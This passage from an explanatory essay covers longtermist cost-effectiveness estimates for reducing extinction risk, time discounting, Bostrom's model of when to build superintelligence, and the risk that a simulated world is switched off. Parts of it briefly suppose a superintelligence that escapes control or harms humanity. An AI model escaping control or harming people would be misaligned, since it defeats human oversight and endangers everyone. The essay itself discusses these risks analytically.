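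His solution, Invariant Value Theory, lines up the possible outcomes from worst to best. It cuts off a small probability *ε* at each end, works out the expected value of what is left, and sees what number this approaches as the cuts get smaller. If *v*(*P*) is the value a fraction *P* of the way along the line, the invariant value is

lim<sub>*ε*→0</sub> ∫<sub>*ε*</sub><sup>1−*ε*</sup> *v*(*P*) d*P*

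This method gives the ordinary expected value whenever one exists. In the Aquila game, the good and bad sides cancel at every stage, so the answer is zero. If saving a child adds the same amount *s* to every outcome, the answer is *s*, so saving the child is better than doing nothing. To compare futures that are not symmetrical, Wilkinson subtracts one line of outcomes from the other before making the cuts.

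Only cutting equal amounts from both ends always gives a symmetrical gamble the value at its centre, which is a reason for a choice that may otherwise look arbitrary. The theory also faces the objection that mixing each of two options with the same chance of a third can change which of the two is better, which expected value theory never allows.

It also brings fanaticism back in a stronger form. If a future with tails this heavy is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the probability of reaching it, even one of 10<sup>−100</sup>, is better than any finite benefit to people today, including saving everyone alive. Wilkinson suspects that no faithful extension of expected value theory can avoid this.

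Limiting utility would avoid this problem, because unlikely, extreme outcomes could no longer add up to an infinite expected utility. But utility would need a lower limit as well as an upper one. With only an upper limit, every option would have an expected utility of minus infinity.

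## Weighing future lives against people alive now

A donor with $100 can buy mosquito nets or help pay for a search for dangerous asteroids. Greaves and MacAskill compare such options by converting each into an expected number of lives. At the $4,000 to $5,000 per life mentioned earlier, $100 spent on mosquito nets saves an expected 0.02 to 0.025 lives.

For asteroids they multiply three numbers. The chance that one more than 10 kilometres across will hit Earth in the next hundred years is about 1 in 150 million. They assume that an impact would have a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that seeing the asteroid in time to deflect it or stockpile food would cut that chance by a twentieth. Finding every remaining asteroid of this size would therefore lower the risk of extinction by

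1/150,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 1 in 300 billion

The search would cost at most $1.2 billion. If we can expect 10<sup>24</sup> future lives, that works out at about 300,000 lives per $100.

Their biosecurity figure uses the $250 billion programme for the world's health systems. They leave out the highest of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three risk estimates and average the other two, which gives a 1 in 22,000 chance that a pandemic will end humanity within a century. The programme removes 1% of that risk. For AI, they have no hard evidence and rely on judgement. They assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove 1% of that risk.

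| Use of $100 | 10<sup>24</sup> future lives | 10<sup>18</sup> future lives | 10<sup>14</sup> future lives | Only the 8 billion alive now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 0.02 to 0.025 | 0.02 to 0.025 | 0.02 to 0.025 | 0.02 to 0.025 |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 | 0.000000002 |
| Pandemic preparation | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 | 0.0000015 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 | 0.008 |

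*Expected lives saved per $100. The last column applies the same reductions in risk to people alive now, and assumes that each catastrophe would kill them all.*

Rows with less evidence behind them have larger numbers. Researchers have tested bednets directly. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit Earth, though the 1% and one-twentieth figures are guesses. The AI row is all guesswork, and it is the only row that clearly beats bednets if there are 10<sup>14</sup> future lives. Thorstad's correction for background risk would lower the numbers in every row except the first. The bednets row might be too low, because it leaves out any descendants of the children saved.

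The figures also depend on how much of the work other people have already done. By 2012 NASA had spent $71 million on finding large asteroids. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that this spending saved 500 million lives per $100, over a thousand times as many as $100 spent on the rest of the search would save.

### Counting only the living

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom also estimated how many years of life extinction would take from people who already exist. They would lose an average of about 40 years each, or 240 billion years in total for six billion people (320 billion for today's eight billion). He thought this was a disaster on roughly the same scale as world poverty, hunger and disease. A utilitarian who cared only about existing people should therefore see extinction as one very important problem among several, and work on whichever one they could do most about.

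The costs per life in the table's last column are much higher, at about $45 billion for asteroid detection and about $69 million for pandemic preparation. But the column counts only deaths in a catastrophe that kills everyone. It leaves out lives saved in smaller disasters, such as when a health system stops a pandemic that would have killed ten million people.

Lewis made a more careful estimate in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018). He started with 7.6 billion people, a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5 years. That leaves 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. This figure is a little low because people who have reached 38 will on average live past 70.5. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly across the years, and a project that would remove a hundredth of that risk for $1 billion a year.

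After allowing for uncertainty in these inputs, Lewis found that a year of the project would save about 330,000 years of life in expectation. The cost per life-year ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, with a mean of $9,200. (Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 gives only about $3,000, but the cases in which the money achieves very little raise the mean.) The best global health charities save a life-year for about $100, by Thorstad's estimate, but Lewis points out that his own figure compares well with what rich countries pay for additional healthcare.

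At 32.5 years per person, $9,200 per life-year is about $300,000 per life. One commenter on Lewis's post instead supposed that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years, and that $1 billion of safety research would remove a hundredth of that risk. This gives $125 per life, much less than the cost of saving a life with bednets. Both calculations leave out future generations, so the difference comes from guesses about how big the risk is and how much it costs to reduce.

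Nuclear war is unlikely to end humanity but could kill most people. An online essay, *prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*, assumes that a nuclear war has a 40% chance of happening within a century and would kill five billion people on average, and that removing a hundredth of the risk would cost $25 billion. That works out to $1,250 per life saved, or $10,000 if the chance of war is only 5%.

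A government usually pays far more than this to protect its own citizens. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on prevention. They start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is

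1 − 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 17%

which is about 1.85% per decade. They count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least five billion people, out of a population that should stay below nine billion until 2035. An American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Suppose the United States values preventing a death at $10 million, and that better vaccines, protective equipment and laboratory safety would lower this risk from 1% to 0.9% for 330 million citizens. The measures would prevent 330,000 deaths in expectation, a benefit worth $3.3 trillion. If the true risk were ten times lower and the measures still removed a tenth of it, they would be worth $330 billion. Neither figure includes benefits to people in other countries or people not yet born.

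### A gamble on much longer lives

All these estimates assume that people alive today have a few decades left. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that some of them might live to see technology that could extend their lives enormously. If so, people who care only about the living have a strong reason to want progress soon, because those who die of old age first will miss it.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this thought to AI that far surpasses human abilities. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once,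 building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

and this is true for any *x* below about 97%. If the technology added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Few people would stake their lives on a coin flip that could double the time they have left, so Bostrom also lets additional years count for less as lives get longer. If the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74, which matches the risk aversion he takes from health economics, the limit in the simple model falls only to about 93%.

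A second model asks how long to wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe if we launch today, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. The waiting time that gives the longest life expectancy is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) ÷ (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

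where ln is the natural logarithm. If the result is negative, it is best to launch at once.

| Risk today | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | no wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | no wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

*Best waiting time for people now alive, from the formula above. Each percentage is a share of the remaining risk.*

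In the middle cell, the risk falls from 50% to about 19% before the launch. Waiting another year would cut it by about two more percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die during that year. Four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so those deaths would cancel out the benefit of the lower risk. When the risk falls by only 1% a year, under the model it is best to launch immediately even at a 50% risk of killing everyone, because people die faster than the technology gets safer.

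The best date also differs from person to person. In the middle example, someone who expects to live five more years should want to launch immediately, while someone who expects to live sixty should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst off would on balance favour an earlier date, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

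In other versions of the model, safety work goes fastest just after the technology becomes available, when researchers can study the real system. In these versions, it is often best to move quickly to that point and then pause for a few months or years before using the technology widely. Bostrom says none of this supports a particular policy on its own, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work into secret military programmes. He also leaves out future generations, the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

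Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, worries that policymakers will take the results as advice anyway. He objects to leaving future generations for a later paper, because a catastrophe might come first. He also thinks the model is wrong about the people it is meant to serve, many of whom care about what happens after their deaths. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He wants the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

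Bostrom says openly that he counts only existing people, but his results are very sensitive to this restriction. If people in the middle example were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later, they could wait almost twenty years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

Other critics say that the model leaves out better ways to live longer. Bostrom does consider that ordinary medicine may improve, and finds that this can justify a longer wait. If medicine alone brought death rates down to one in 1,400 a year, superintelligence would add no years to people's lives, and no risk would be worth taking to get it under a model that counted only years of life. Critics also point out that the worst outcome in the model is death, although a powerful AI, or the people who controlled it, might do worse things to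 us than kill us.

Bostrom notes that *x* could also be the fraction of people who die rather than the chance that everyone does. Killing 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years would then count as a slight improvement, since the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Someone who rejects that trade may still accept a 97% risk that everyone dies, because each person would then have the same chance of surviving. But they can't defend that choice just by pointing to the average.

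### Giving later lives less weight

Instead of ignoring future people, one could count them for less the later they live. With pure time discounting at 1% a year, a happy year that begins next year is worth 1/1.01 of one that begins now, the year after that 1/1.01<sup>2</sup>, and so on. An endless stream worth 1 every year then adds up to

1/1.01 + 1/1.01<sup>2</sup> + 1/1.01<sup>3</sup> + … = 1/0.01 = 100

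so if the world stayed as it is forever, its whole future would be worth about a hundred years of it.

Under a discount of this kind, even an enormous population counts for very little if it lives late enough. After 10,000 years, the weight given to each life has fallen to less than one part in 10<sup>43</sup>. A civilisation of 10<sup>38</sup> people at that time, Sandberg's figure for settlement across many galaxies, would count for less than one person alive today.

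Even so, most of the loss from extinction would fall on future people at a rate of 1% a year, though not at 3%. Suppose the population stays at eight billion and everyone alive has 40 years left. At 1%, the future is worth 800 billion years of life, and the living account for about 260 billion of them. At 3%, the total falls to about 270 billion, and the living account for around 70% of it.

The main objection to pure time discounting is that a date seems a poor reason to care less about somebody. At 1% a year, a person in 1526 should have thought one death in their own time worse than 140 deaths in ours. The economist Frank Ramsey called the practice "ethically indefensible" in 1928, as Beard and Kaczmarek recall in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*. But he kept a place for it in his theory of saving, because people do prefer to have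 good things sooner. The formula economists have drawn from his work is

discount rate = δ + η*g*

where δ is pure time preference, *g* is economic growth, and η measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value as people get richer. If growth is 2% a year and η is 1.5, the rate is 3% even when δ is zero. This is a reason to care less about giving future people another thousand dollars, since they will probably be richer than we are. It does not make saving their lives any less important.

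Another reason for discounting is that there may be nobody left to benefit. The Stern Review set δ at 0.1% a year to allow for the chance of extinction, which makes an endless, constant stream of benefits worth about 1,000 years of those benefits. The arithmetic is the same as before, but a person who lives in 500 years counts fully, and the discount reflects a roughly 40% chance that humanity won't last that long. A fixed rate can't be used to value an action that changes the risk of extinction, because the action changes the rate. Beard and Kaczmarek say that the rate should include only background risk.

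In *The Paradox of Doom*, a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient because they discount the future for the chance of extinction. A selfish person also discounts for the chance of their own death. If that chance is 1% a year and the chance of extinction is 0.1%, their discount rate is about 1.1%. A family of constant size that cares about its descendants as much as itself discounts only for extinction, at 0.1%.

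Suppose everyone learns that the risk of extinction is 1% a year. The selfish person's discount rate rises to about 2%, so an endless stream of benefits loses a little under half its value for them, while for the family it loses nine-tenths. Learning that extinction is more likely therefore reduces the incentive to invest in the future most for the people who cared most about the future.

The paper makes an exception for measures that people expect to lower the risk itself. If the family could permanently halve a risk of 1% a year, its future would be worth 200 years instead of 100. The paradox therefore better explains why frightened people might stop saving or planting forests than why they would refuse to pay for an effective vaccine.

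Few people act on rates anywhere near this low. A review of experiments cited in the paper puts the average adult's discount rate at about 33% a year, which makes the whole future worth roughly three years of the present. That may help explain why societies neglect distant risks, but it is a poor guide to how much a distant life matters, since people who discount at that rate would also neglect their own old age.

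### Duties to contemporaries

Most people think that parents may save their own child before several strangers. If we also owe more to people we live and work with, we may have stronger duties to our contemporaries than to people in the distant future. Beard and Kaczmarek discuss Mogensen's suggestion that whole generations can have duties like a parent's. The next generation will literally be our children, and later ones will be more and more distant relatives. Mogensen accepts that these duties depend on distance in the family tree, not distance in time.

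The effect of such duties depends on whether they weaken with every generation. If we counted each contemporary as much as a thousand future people, 10<sup>14</sup> future lives would still have the weight of 10<sup>11</sup> present ones, over twelve times as many as there are people alive. But if our concern halved with each generation, all later generations together would count for

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

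generation like our own. With 30 years to a generation, this is the same as discounting at about 2.3% a year. It seems too steep for strangers. A great-great-grandchild may matter less to us than a child, but it is hard to believe that someone ten generations from now matters a thousand times less than a living person we will never meet.

Harry Lloyd looks for a basis for special duties between strangers who live at the same time. In his example, Betty can stop only one of two missiles. One will hit a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other will hit a town of 6,000 in seventy years. Lloyd thinks she has a special duty to the first town because she and its residents can influence much the same part of the future, and so share moral burdens. Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that merely being able to affect the same events creates such a duty. If it did, people who might have owned slaves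 together would have special duties to each other for that reason.

Their own argument uses the example of a mine with two collapsed shafts, A and B, and a tunnel that people can pass through only from A to B. Only miners in shaft A can rescue others trapped there, while miners from either shaft can help those in B. If everyone should receive equal care, the miners in A should look after their own shaft first. Likewise, only people alive now can help each other now, while both they and later generations can help people in the future.

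This is a good reason to leave future poverty mostly to future people, who will probably be richer, but it does not apply to extinction. If a catastrophe ends humanity this century, nobody will be alive later to help, so only we can provide whatever protection from extinction we owe to later generations. Beard and Kaczmarek themselves conclude that caring less about later wellbeing probably does not weaken the case for reducing existential risk.

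### How much we can ask of people now

If future lives count as much as present ones, they can justify almost any sacrifice. If there will be 10<sup>14</sup> of them, lowering the risk of extinction by one in 10,000 would be worth as much as saving ten billion lives, more than everyone on Earth. Shulman and Thornley say that the longtermist argument "overshoots" for this reason. Longtermists use it to argue that governments should do more about pandemics and nuclear war, but it also implies that governments should demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation for minute reductions in risk, which voters would never accept.

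They suggest that longtermists ask governments only for what cost-benefit analysis supports, plus some measures that mainly help later generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild. Spending on these extra measures would depend on how much the public was willing to pay. They argue that this would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy. That is plausible if the cheapest measures achieve most of the possible reduction, which is an empirical question about things like vaccines and treaties. Someone who values future generations could also accept limits on what we may demand of one another, and so reject policies that ask too much of people alive now.

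Such limits matter more for how much we should give than for where we should give it. A donor who has already decided to give $100 makes the same sacrifice whether the money buys bed nets or asteroid surveys. Greaves and MacAskill also restrict their main comparison to ways of helping the far future that do no net harm in the near term. But if the donor chooses the surveys, a child may still die for lack of a bed net, and the donor might owe that child an explanation.

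The child could object that nobody else has nearly as much at stake. Suppose a $5 net lowers a child's chance of dying by 1 in 1,000, or $5,000 per life saved. The whole $1.2 billion asteroid search would lower each person's chance of dying by only 1 in 300 billion. Comparing people's claims one at a time, instead of adding them up, strongly favors the nets, even if 10<sup>24</sup> future people would each gain an equally tiny chance of existing. But if the asteroid does come, each person it kills will lose as much as the child would. Comparing chances beforehand leaves this out, and the same method could excuse any danger spread thinly enough over enough people.

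### A collider and the end of the world

Around 2000, physicists debated one such danger, that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group used the rate at which stars explode to argue that the chance of this over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, or one in 50 million, and called the bound safe. At that bound, each person's risk would have been about the same as an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack.

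Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that upper bound of 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called this calculation "absurd". Kent replies that nobody would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. By the usual standards of risk analysis, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number. Kent accepts that the true risk may well have been zero, but questions whether the bound alone should have reassured anyone.

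To find a better limit, he borrowed one from British rules on nuclear waste, which do not allow a risk above 10<sup>−6</sup> a year of an accident that would kill about five people. For an accident that would kill everyone, the same number of expected deaths gives

10<sup>−6</sup> × 5 ÷ (6 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>−15</sup> a year

This limit is still based only on the people alive at the time. Kent then supposed that Earth would have a population of about 10<sup>10</sup> for another billion years. With lives of a century each, that makes 10<sup>17</sup> lives, ten million times as many as extinction would end directly. If future lives count as much as present ones, the limit has to be ten million times stricter, or 10<sup>−22</sup> a year. With Greaves and MacAskill's 10<sup>24</sup> future lives, it would be about 10<sup>−29</sup> a year.

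It would be hard to show that any experiment is that safe. Some people in the debate proposed a looser test, under which a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 10<sup>−9</sup> a year. Kent finds this unconvincing, because an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out that people die of other causes anyway. He has more sympathy for the objection that his limits ignore benefits. If future lives count when we assess an experiment's risks, they also count when we assess its benefits, and the chance that a discovery in physics will one day save or improve a vast number of lives may be larger than 10<sup>−22</sup>.

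The stricter limit also depends on giving lives in the distant future full weight. At a discount rate of 1% a year, Kent's billion years would be worth about a hundred years of the present population, or 10<sup>10</sup> lives of a century each. That is roughly the number of people the accident would kill directly, so counting future lives would only roughly halve the limit of 10<sup>−15</sup>.

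## The risk that a simulated world is switched off

A particle collider could destroy the Earth only through some physical process. If our world is a computer simulation, it could also end because somebody stopped the program. This is worth worrying about only if we have some reason to think we might be simulated, and the best-known reason comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*

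Bostrom calls a civilisation posthuman once it has most of the technology that physics allows. Such a civilisation could run ancestor simulations, which are detailed simulations of the mental lives of its forebears or of people like them. He argues that at least one of these claims is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level ever become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run many ancestor simulations.
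3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours is living in a simulation.

Let *f*<sub>P</sub> be the fraction of civilisations that become posthuman, *f*<sub>I</sub> the fraction of those that are interested in ancestor simulations, and *N* the average number that an interested civilisation runs. The fraction of people like us who are simulated is then

*f*<sub>P</sub> × *f*<sub>I</sub> × *N* ÷ (*f*<sub>P</sub> × *f*<sub>I</sub> × *N* + 1)

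If one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, and each of these runs a million, the product is 100 and the fraction is 100/101, or about 99%. If *N* is enormous, the fraction is close to 1 unless *f*<sub>P</sub> or *f*<sub>I</sub> is close to zero.

*N* could be enormous because a single planet-sized computer, of the kind assumed in *Astronomical Waste*, could simulate all of human history very quickly. Bostrom allows for 100 billion people so far, with 50 years of life each. At 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second per brain, that makes about 1.5 × 10<sup>37</sup> operations, so a computer performing 10<sup>42</sup> a second could get through them more than 60,000 times a second. (His own total is about fifteen times lower, apparently because of a slip in the arithmetic, but the argument works with either figure.)

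In 2025 the astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued that a universe like ours could not simulate another like it. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, an online essay, replies that this misses the premise of Bostrom's simulation argument. Bostrom had already ruled out simulating a whole universe down to the quantum level, barring radically new physics. Simulators would need only enough detail to keep the inhabitants from noticing anything odd. They could leave out most of the inside of the Earth, and fill in what an electron microscope shows only when somebody looks.

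The argument rests on two philosophical assumptions. One is substrate-independence, the view that a mind does not need a biological brain, so a computer that reproduced what a brain does in enough detail, perhaps down to single synapses, would be conscious. The other is what Bostrom calls a bland indifference principle. If you knew that some fraction of people like you were simulated, and had no evidence about whether you were one of them, your confidence that you are simulated should equal that fraction. Similarly, if 30% of people carry a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects, you should be 30% confident that you carry it until you take a test.

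None of this shows that the third claim is true. Bostrom suggests dividing our confidence roughly evenly among the three, which makes the chance that we are simulated about one in three. Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, argues for much higher odds. Suppose that if we are not simulated, there is a 90% chance that nobody ever simulates people like us, and a 10% chance that simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones by 100 to 1. In the second case, we are 100 times as likely to be simulated as not. So for every 100 parts of probability that we are unsimulated, 10 fall in the second case, and there are at least 1,000 parts that we are simulated. The odds that we are simulated are therefore at least ten to one, even though the starting assumption made large numbers of simulations unlikely. Thomas admits that some of our evidence may count against our being simulated. For instance,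 we seem to live in a vast and mostly lifeless universe, which few simulators would have reason to build in full.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) ranked simulation shutdown third among the ways intelligent life from Earth might suddenly go extinct. He put it below the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology and below nuclear war, but above badly programmed superintelligence and engineered germs. He meant the order only as a starting point for discussion, but thought it would be dishonest to leave shutdown off the list unless someone refuted the simulation argument.

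### Why simulators might end a run

The simplest reason to switch off a simulation is that it would need too much computing power. Bostrom notes that this might be true of simulating even one posthuman civilisation, in which case we should expect our simulation to stop when we are about to become posthuman. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, list ten possible causes of shutdown and judge an overloaded computer the most probable.

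They think this matters most if the simulators save computing power by leaving out detail, because some activities would force them to put it back. Simulators can't easily fake a computer's output, since its users may check the answers. Turchin and colleagues estimate that the Bitcoin network performed about 10<sup>23</sup> operations a second in 2019. At the lowest estimate for a brain, 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, eight billion brains need about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup>, so one such network could noticeably increase the computing power needed to simulate us. The increase would still be trivial for a computer that performs 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second.

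The load stops being trivial if simulated people start running ancestor simulations of their own, because all the computing has to happen in the unsimulated physical world. If every civilisation runs a thousand simulations, the computer there has to support a thousand at the first level, a million at the second and a billion at the third. Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, calls this the hanging problem, because a program that keeps simulating itself never finishes. Programmers today usually terminate a runaway program and start it again.

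The simulators could change the simulation instead, for example by making the computers inside it fail or by removing people's desire to build them. But this might make the simulation useless for research. To find out what caused the First World War, historians might run thousands of simulations with slightly different starting conditions and see how often war broke out. If they altered the simulated people's psychology, they would learn little about the real war. Someone who only wanted entertainment could watch a single run and might not mind the changes. Greene thinks research is at least as likely a purpose as entertainment, so we should take seriously the possibility that simulators would rather stop a run than alter it.

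A simulation might also be stopped because it had served its purpose. Turchin and colleagues imagine aliens who wonder why they see no other civilisations, and who simulate many to learn how often they destroy themselves. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, adds that simulators might end a world because it contained too much suffering, or because its inhabitants were about to create a superintelligence that could escape. *Business models for the simulation hypothesis* (2024) lists more mundane causes, such as software bugs, faulty hardware, hackers, and an operator who wants the machine for something else.

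Saad points out that even a risk of shutdown we could do nothing about, such as a power cut in the simulators' universe, matters to our plans because, like any other background risk, it lowers the expected value of the distant future.

### Margaret's choice

The inhabitants may have more influence over nesting, since they decide whether to run simulations. Greene begins with Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her own past with small variations. Each takes a few seconds, but from the inside it is indistinguishable from ordinary life. To prevent nesting, the program terminates any simulation in which the simulated Margaret chooses to run it, and lets every other simulated Margaret live out a natural lifespan. Margaret would love to see the results, but if she is already in a simulation, running the program will end her life.

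| | Margaret is unsimulated | Margaret is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| She runs the program | 1 | −1 |
| She does not | 0 | 0 |

Evidential decision theory judges an act by how well things can be expected to go, given that you do it. The simulated Margarets have the same reasons as the original, so if Margaret runs the program, the original probably ran it too. Suppose that this is certain, and that the program creates a million simulations. Her chance of being the original is then about one in a million, and the expected value of running the program is about

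0.000001 × 1 + 0.999999 × (−1) ≈ −1

Not running the program is worth 0, so she should not run it. This holds even if her choice does not perfectly match the original's, as long as running the program would make it more likely than not that she is simulated.

Causal decision theory considers only what her choice would bring about. Running the program cannot turn an original Margaret into a simulated one, so the calculation uses her present confidence, *q*, that running it would terminate her. The expected value is

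(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−1) = 1 − 2*q*

which is positive if *q* is below one half.

However, *q* depends on what she expects to do. If she is sure that she will refrain, she can infer that the original refrained for the same reasons, so there are no simulations and running the program would be safe. If she is sure that she will run it, she is almost certainly simulated and running it would kill her. For simplicity, let *q* equal her confidence that she will run the program. At 20%, running it is worth 0.6, so she leans towards running it. Above 50%, the value is negative and she leans towards refraining. Greene reports that some causal decision theorists, including Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce, would say that their theory recommends neither option in this case.

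Greene agrees with those who find it intuitively irrational to run the program. He compares the choice to a case by the philosopher Andy Egan, in which a man can press a button that kills all psychopaths but is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it.

The payoffs of 1 and −1 make seeing the results as good as dying would be bad, which Greene admits is unrealistically generous to the program. Suppose instead that termination is *K* times as bad as success is good. The causal expected value becomes

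(1 − *q*) − *Kq* = 1 − (1 + *K*)*q*

so running the program is worthwhile only if *q* is below 1/(1 + *K*). When *K* is 1 the threshold is one half, as before. When *K* is 10 it is about 9%, and when *K* is 1,000 it is about 0.1%.

For a whole civilisation, *K* depends on which lives we count as lost in a shutdown. Suppose that running ancestor simulations would do as much good as saving eight million lives. If only the eight billion people alive now count, *K* is 1,000. If a shutdown would also prevent 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, and they count equally, *K* is 12.5 million and the threshold falls to one in 12.5 million. With 10<sup>24</sup> future lives, it falls below 10<sup>−17</sup>. Two people who agree that the chance of shutdown is one in 10,000 could still disagree about whether to run the simulations, because one counts future lives and the other does not. With the largest numbers,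 the decision also depends on whether we should accept fanaticism.

### Whether our situation is like Margaret's

Margaret knows what will happen if she is in a simulation and runs the program. We don't, so Greene adds what he calls the scientific-conduct premise, that running an experiment is irrational unless it is "exceedingly improbable" that the experiment would destroy us. He thinks scientists already accept this. If safety reviewers had found even a 0.001% chance that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the world, the work could have continued only if its rewards were extreme and physicists showed that they could not get them more safely.

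In the formula above, refusing a 0.001% risk implies that *K* is at least about 100,000. This is a modest figure if the alternative is the end of humanity, and Kent's limits for colliders were much stricter. But the premise is too simple as a general rule, because an experiment might protect us from a greater danger. A society facing a 10% risk of extinction could reasonably accept a 1% risk of extinction to remove it.

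If the premise applies to ancestor simulations, it affects both what we should do and what we should believe. If Margaret expects to refrain for reasons the original would share, she should conclude that she is the original. Likewise, if civilisations capable of running ancestor simulations are usually too cautious to do so, the second of Bostrom's three claims is true, and we are probably not simulated. Greene concludes that, if the model fits us, we should never run ancestor simulations and should believe that our world is not simulated.

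He considers several ways the model might not fit. Our simulators might allow some nesting, but we could not know how many levels they allowed or whether ours was the last. If we adopted a rule of stopping our simulations before they ran simulations of their own, that should not reassure us either, because it would suggest that our simulators had adopted the same rule.

Greene argues that we cannot predict the morals of posthumans when our own differ so widely, so we cannot count on the simulators feeling obliged to move us to some kind of paradise before they end the run. For now, he thinks, hoping for this is like speculative theology. Our ignorance of the simulators' motives therefore makes shutdown neither exceedingly improbable nor probable. The argument works only if the burden of proof falls on the people who want to run the simulations.

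The simulators might also be reckless, or not mind being terminated themselves. Greene answers that the same could be true of people with nuclear weapons or self-replicating nanobots. If advanced civilisations cannot restrain such people, they mostly destroy themselves, and the first of the three claims is true. If they can, they should be able to prevent dangerous simulations too. Recklessness would also make Margaret's choice easier, because she could no longer infer from her own caution that she was not simulated, so *q* would stay high even if she expected to refrain.

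Turchin and colleagues give a stronger version of this objection. They think aliens, rather than our descendants, are the most likely simulators. Margaret's decision is evidence about the original's because they think alike, but we have much less reason to expect minds unlike ours to reason as we do. In an infinite universe, some of them would take the risk. Our caution would then be weak evidence about whether we are simulated, although it might still keep us from being shut down.

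Thomas also questions Greene's claim, which follows Bostrom, that people who are about to run ancestor simulations should conclude that they are almost certainly in one. Suppose an unsimulated world runs 100 simulations, each of those runs another 100, and the process stops there. The simulated worlds then outnumber the unsimulated one by 10,100 to 1. But only 101 worlds run any simulations, and 100 of them are simulated. Finding simulations running in your own world would therefore lower the odds that you were simulated to 100 to 1. Those odds are still high, but only because the example assumes so many simulations.

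This does not affect Margaret, because each of her simulated copies finishes the program. We don't know whether simulated civilisations usually get that far. If most simulations end earlier, for whatever reason, reaching that point would be evidence that we were not in a simulation.

Another objection is that the argument proves too much, since every computer adds to the load on the simulators' machine, as do population growth and the exploration of other planets. Greene replies that a computer proving theorems, however large, needs a limited amount of computing power that the simulators could predict, whereas nested simulations multiply without limit unless something stops them. This is a good reason to think that ancestor simulations are riskier than most technology. But even a limited demand can exceed what the simulators are willing to supply, and Bostrom's worry that simulating a single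 posthuman civilisation might take too much computing power does not depend on nesting.

### Experiments that could reveal a simulation

Long before we can run ancestor simulations, we may be able to look for signs that we are in one. In 2012 Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage suggested that simulators might represent space as a grid of points, and that this grid might affect the energies of the most powerful cosmic rays. Scientific American's *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* quotes Davoudi on how physicists might look for such signs, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who says we could never prove that we are not in a simulation, because simulators could fake any evidence.

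Turchin and colleagues describe another test, based on random errors in computer memory. If these errors came from radiation striking the simulators' hardware, their rate should not depend on where in our world the computer is. But the errors became much rarer after researchers moved a computer into a shielded underground bunker, so they apparently came from radiation in our own world.

Greene calls a result like this "boring" because it gives at most very weak evidence that we are not simulated. A "shocking" result would show that we are. He compares such an experiment to testing whether a gun is loaded by playing a round of Russian roulette, where you learn very little if the gun doesn't fire and don't survive to learn anything if it does.

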